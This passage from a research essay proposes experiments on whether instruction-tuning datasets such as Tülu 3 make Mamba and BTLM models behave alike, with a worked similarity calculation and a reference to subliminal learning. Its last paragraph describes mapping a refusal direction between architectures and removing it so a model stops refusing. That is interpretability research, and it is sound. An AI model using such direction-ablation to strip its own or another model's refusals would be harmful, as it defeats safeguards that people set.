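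The controlled comparison by Paulo and colleagues cannot separate the two stages either. Mamba and BTLM shared both SlimPajama and OpenHermes, which makes them a good pair for studying architecture but not for tracing a similarity to one of the datasets. That would take another round of tuning on the same base models:

1. Measure how similar the untuned Mamba and BTLM are, for example in their responses to harmful and harmless prompts.
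2. Tune one copy of each on Tülu 3.
3. Tune another copy of Mamba on a different instruction dataset of the same size that covers the same tasks, with responses from other teacher models.
4. Compare the BTLM model with both Mamba models.

If $S$ is the measured similarity, the part that comes from sharing a dataset is

$$D = S(\text{same dataset}) - S(\text{different datasets})$$

Suppose $S$ is 0.40 before tuning, 0.55 when both models train on Tülu 3, and 0.50 when they train on different datasets. Tuning on the same data raised similarity by 0.15, but 0.10 of that came from instruction tuning of any kind, which leaves a $D$ of 0.05. Repeating the experiment with models pretrained on separate corpora would show whether $D$ depends on a common starting point, as subliminal learning largely does.

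As a first step that takes less compute, researchers can compare the Olmo siblings' public checkpoints before and after training on Dolci. But without a model tuned on other data, they couldn't tell whether a rise in similarity came from Dolci or from instruction tuning in general.

Refusal is also an awkward behavior to test, because web text already contains so much about what is harmful. An arbitrary rule would be cleaner. Researchers could use the same examples to train a transformer and a Mamba model to refuse every question about gardening, a topic that both base models can recognize but that pretraining gives them no reason to refuse. They would then fit a rotation on text about other subjects and use it to map the direction behind the transformer's new refusals into Mamba. If removing that direction made Mamba answer gardening questions again, while removing a random one did not,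 the shared examples would be the most likely reason that both models refuse in the same way.
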